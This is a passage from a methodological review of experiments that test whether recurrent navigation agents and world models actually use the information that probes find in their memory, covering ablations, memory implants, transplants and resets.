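Rodrigues and Kang favor a third explanation, that the network spreads its computation widely. To look for a small set of important features, they trained sparse autoencoders on the states. Removing the 50 most active features lowered the share of valid mazes by 2.99 points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.35. In a network retrained on Sudoku with a more exact method, removing 50 features lowered accuracy by almost 30 points, whether they were the most active or random. These results are decent evidence that very active features are not special, but weaker evidence that no small set of vital features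 exists, because the most active features need not be the most useful ones.

The network is also not a navigation policy. A policy with a camera has a greater need to keep certain facts in memory, because it can't observe the whole map again.

### A warning signal that doesn't cause the trouble

Aadithiyan (2026), in *Reading the Room*, examined a world model, a network that predicts what its sensors will register next and can run ahead on its own predictions. This one has a 256-unit GRU and models simple control tasks such as swinging up a pole on a cart. A linear probe on its hidden state could detect "confusion", meaning that the model had recently been wrong for several steps. The probe's output closely followed a fading count of recent surprises:

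$$C_t = \sum_i \gamma^i\, \mathbb{1}[\text{surprise}_{t-i} > \text{median}]$$

The bracket is 1 for each step with above-median surprise and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a surprise 13 steps ago counts about half as much as one now. This discounted count explained 80% of the variance in the probe's score, compared with 52% for the current surprise alone.

Removing the probe's direction $v$ lowered the probe's score by 0.586, while removing 50 random directions changed it by an average of 0.001. Geometry nearly guarantees a gap like this for any linear probe, whether or not the network uses what the probe found. The score depends on $v \cdot h$, which is zero for every state $h$ once $v$ is removed. A random direction in 256 dimensions is almost at right angles to $v$, so removing it barely affects the score.

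Half of the effect remained ten steps later, which is more informative because it shows that the network carries the signal forward in its memory. The ablation also changed 82% of decisions about whether to check a real observation, compared with 25% for random directions. But those decisions came from a rule Aadithiyan had added, which compares the probe's own score with a threshold.

The world model's own performance is a better test of use, and here the direction made no visible difference. With the direction removed, the model reconstructed the next observation about as well as it did with a random direction removed, and its imagined futures drifted from reality by about as much. Removing the direction also had no clear effect on next-step prediction error in any of five separately trained models. In the intact model, the signal did correlate with greater drift (about 0.39), but Aadithiyan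 concludes that it marks unreliable states without causing the unreliability. The abstract's statement that the signal is "causally used" therefore holds for the probe and the added rule, but not for the model's predictions.

One reason for caution is that the direction lies about 88 degrees away from the 50 directions in which the hidden state varies most. Removing it may hardly change the state, just as fixing a nearly constant unit at its mean hardly does. The experiment also used random actions instead of a trained policy, which might well use such a signal, for example to slow down when its predictions have been poor.

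### Directions that change over time

A fixed direction can also miss information because a recurrent network keeps transforming its memory. In a world model of two moving objects, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Compact but Moving*, changed the memory along four directions, which was enough to alter an object's predicted velocity. They then let the model run without new observations and tracked the difference $\delta_k$ between the changed and unchanged memories. For small changes, this difference follows

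$$\delta_{k+1} \approx J_k\, \delta_k$$

where the matrix $J_k$ describes how each memory value at the next step responds to each value at the current one.

After one step, only 0.8% to 13.7% of the squared difference still lay in the original four directions, depending on the trained network. Between 86.9% and 97.4% lay in four new directions, which Chen and Liu found by multiplying the original ones by $J_k$. So the change had mostly moved to a different part of the memory, but that part was still small.

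If a navigation agent's memory works this way, it may store the fact that it has searched the kitchen along one direction as it leaves and along another 20 steps later. A probe trained on the earlier memory states would find the wrong direction for the later ones, and removing that direction late in the episode would look harmless. One remedy is to train a separate probe for each delay. Wijmans and colleagues did this to recover where their blind agents had been up to 256 steps earlier, but did not ablate the directions they found.

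### Implanting a settled memory

In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues gave a navigation agent the memory of a successful run. The agent has a GRU, moves through mazes on a 10-by-10 grid, and sees only the 3-by-3 block of squares around it. Each time it reaches the goal, it returns to the start with its memory intact, so it can take a better route on the next attempt. It usually needs about 250 steps to settle on a good route. After that, its hidden state follows the same closed loop on every attempt.

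The researchers took a hidden state from such a loop and implanted it in an agent at the start of an episode. The most common settling time fell from about 250 steps to about 50. Implanting a complete memory state is therefore enough to let the agent skip most of its exploration, just as substituting a goal code was enough to send Banino and colleagues' agent to a false goal.

To find out which part of the memory does this, Li and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis. They turned each route into a picture, $f$, that is bright along the path and fades away from it. They then found the direction $u$ in the hidden state and the direction $w$ in the pictures that maximize the correlation between $u \cdot h$ and $w \cdot f$, and repeated this for further pairs. In the trained agents, the first ten pairs all had correlations above 0.7. In a random network forced to produce the same actions,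 the correlations dropped sharply after the third pair.

They then randomised one part of the settled state before implanting it:

| Memory at the start of the episode | Most common settling time |
|---|---|
| Empty | About 250 steps |
| Complete settled state | About 50 steps |
| Only the dimensions most correlated with the route, the rest random | About 50 steps |
| The most correlated dimensions random, the rest intact | About 250 steps |

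This is better evidence than most ablations provide, because general damage can't easily explain it. Randomising everything outside the top dimensions severely disturbs the memory, but it did no visible harm. The experiment also used the agent's own trained policy, with no new network to interpret the memory.

Li and colleagues go further and call the other dimensions causally irrelevant to the task, but their test does not establish this. They randomised those dimensions only once, and their perturbation tests show that a disturbed hidden state soon returns to its loop. The network may have restored the other dimensions from the top ones within a few steps and then used them all. Randomising the other dimensions at every step would test this.

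The last row also supports only a narrow claim of necessity. The agent needed the top dimensions to benefit from the implanted memory, but without them it still settled on a route in the usual 250 steps. We don't know which fact it used, because dimensions chosen for their correlation with a whole route could hold the layout of the walls, the position of the goal, or just a sequence of turns.

The paper analyses several kinds of agent and game but reports this test only for GRU maze agents trained with an evolutionary method. It gives the results as histograms of settling times, not as success rates or SPL.

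A very similar 2025 preprint, *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, has the same first author and reports the same peaks at 250 and 50 steps, so it is not an independent replication. Its claim that disturbing the key dimensions doubles the path length and halves the success rate is stronger than its histograms support. The histograms show the agent returning to its normal settling time, not doing worse than an agent with an empty memory.

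### Cutting the blind agents' memory short

Wijmans and colleagues used a collision probe to find out what their blind agents' memory contains, and a separate experiment to test how much of that memory the agents need. At every step, they rebuilt the memory from scratch using only the last $k$ observations and let the agent act on it. Performance improved as $k$ increased to about 1,000 steps, in which the agent travels 89 metres on average.

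This test intervenes on the trained agent itself and doesn't require choosing units, directions or concepts. It provides good evidence that the agent uses information from hundreds of steps ago, but doesn't show what that information is.

The figure of 1,000 steps is less certain. Rebuilding the memory from the last 100 observations treats them as an episode that began 100 steps ago, but an agent that had started there might have moved differently. The shortened history can therefore be unlike anything in training. To check this, the researchers trained new agents with limited memory from the start. These did better than the original agent did under the same limit, so part of the original agent's drop in performance came from the unfamiliar histories. But even with 256 steps, the longest memory the researchers could train, the new agents did not match an agent with unlimited memory.

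### Giving the memory to a second agent

Wijmans and colleagues also copied the first agent's final memory, after it had walked from a start to a target, into a second agent, which then had to make the same journey. The second agent had the same design but its own weights, trained for this purpose. Its SPL was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first agent.

The fairest estimate of the memory's contribution to this 22-point gain is about 13 points, because a second agent trained with an empty memory scored only that much lower, at roughly 72%. Part of the other 9 points arises because the researchers dropped the 5% of episodes in which the first agent had failed. Failures score zero, so the first agent's SPL on the episodes it completed was 62.9/0.951, or about 66%.

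Those 13 points still show that the memory contains useful spatial information. Memory from an untrained agent that was moved along the same route helped no more than an empty memory. The transplanted memory also helped just as much on the return journey, so it was not just a list of moves to repeat. The second agent skipped many of the first agent's detours and sometimes cut through space that the first had never visited.

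However, the second agent was trained to interpret this memory, much as a probe is, except that it outputs movements instead of a prediction. The experiment shows what another network can extract from the memory, but the first agent may never have used the same information. For example, if the memory indicated that a gap behind the sofa was free, the second agent could learn to go through it even if the first agent's policy did not use that information.

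A more direct test would return the first agent to the start with its own memory and no further training. This would suit Li and colleagues' maze agents, which kept their memory each time they returned to the start during training. The blind agents always began with an empty memory, so a full one would be unfamiliar to them and a failure would be hard to interpret.

### Resetting a real robot's memory

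The memory resets of Janny and colleagues show how these tests work outside a simulator. Their robot normally clears its memory once its sensors put it within 2 metres of the goal. The researchers compared this with never clearing the memory and with additional resets at regular intervals:

| When the robot's memory is set to zero | Success rate | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 40% | 32.3% |
| Near the goal only | 100% | 63.3% |
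| Near the goal and every 30 seconds | 85% | 58.9% |
| Near the goal and every 10 seconds | 80% | 59.9% |
| Near the goal and every 3 seconds | 75% | 55.9% |

The first two rows differ most. This may be because the memory does more harm than good near the goal, or because each reset also changed the robot's input. The robot receives the goal's fixed position relative to where the episode began, and has to use that to work out where the goal is. At every reset, the researchers made the robot's current position the new starting point and redefined the goal to match, to avoid confusing the robot. A reset therefore removes old memories and also makes the goal easier to locate. Janny and colleagues say this refresh helps with the last metre and keeps the robot from stopping too soon.

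The results of the additional resets fit the idea that the robot uses its memory to explore. With frequent resets, it forgot where it had already looked and got stuck. The average efficiency of successful runs (SPL divided by the success rate) also supports this. It rises from 0.63 with a reset only near the goal to 0.75 with a reset every 3 seconds, as expected if the robot now failed mainly on routes that needed a detour.

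However, the experiment used few episodes. The results table lists 14, but success rates of 85%, 80% and 75% fit 17, 16 and 15 successes in 20 episodes. If every condition had 20 episodes, the fall from 100% to 75% has a p-value of about 0.05, and the differences between the three intervals could easily be due to chance.

### Choosing between the tests

| What the experimenter changes | What the test assumes | When it can hide a dependence | When it can suggest a false one |
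|---|---|---|---|
| A set of units | The concept sits mainly in those units | Other units hold copies, or the concept is spread widely | The units also carry something else the policy needs |
| A direction | The policy reads the concept along a known, fixed direction | The direction turns over time, or a second direction holds a copy | The direction overlaps with one for another fact |
| The whole memory | The agent can act normally on the new state | The sensors quickly restore what was lost | The new state is unfamiliar or conflicts with what the agent sees |

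If removing the distance direction makes an agent stop in the wrong place but removing the top 20 distance units doesn't, the policy probably uses distance information spread across many units. If removing the units has this effect but removing the direction doesn't, those units may matter for some other reason, or the probe may have found the wrong direction. If only replacing the whole memory has an effect, the agent depends on something it remembers, but there is little reason yet to think it is the distance.

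An experimenter can also replace only the component of the memory along one direction, using its value from another episode. This is more precise than swapping the whole memory, and the new value is one the network produces naturally. Mini and colleagues did the same with whole channels in their maze network. Suppose an agent is 6 metres from its target, and the experimenter replaces the component along the distance direction with its value from an episode in which the target was 0.2 metres away. If the agent stops at once, and doesn't stop when the replacement comes from another episode at 6 metres, the policy almost certainly uses that direction to decide when to stop. If the agent keeps walking after the 0.2-metre swap, the experimenter should repeat the swap with the whole memory before concluding that the policy doesn't use a remembered distance.
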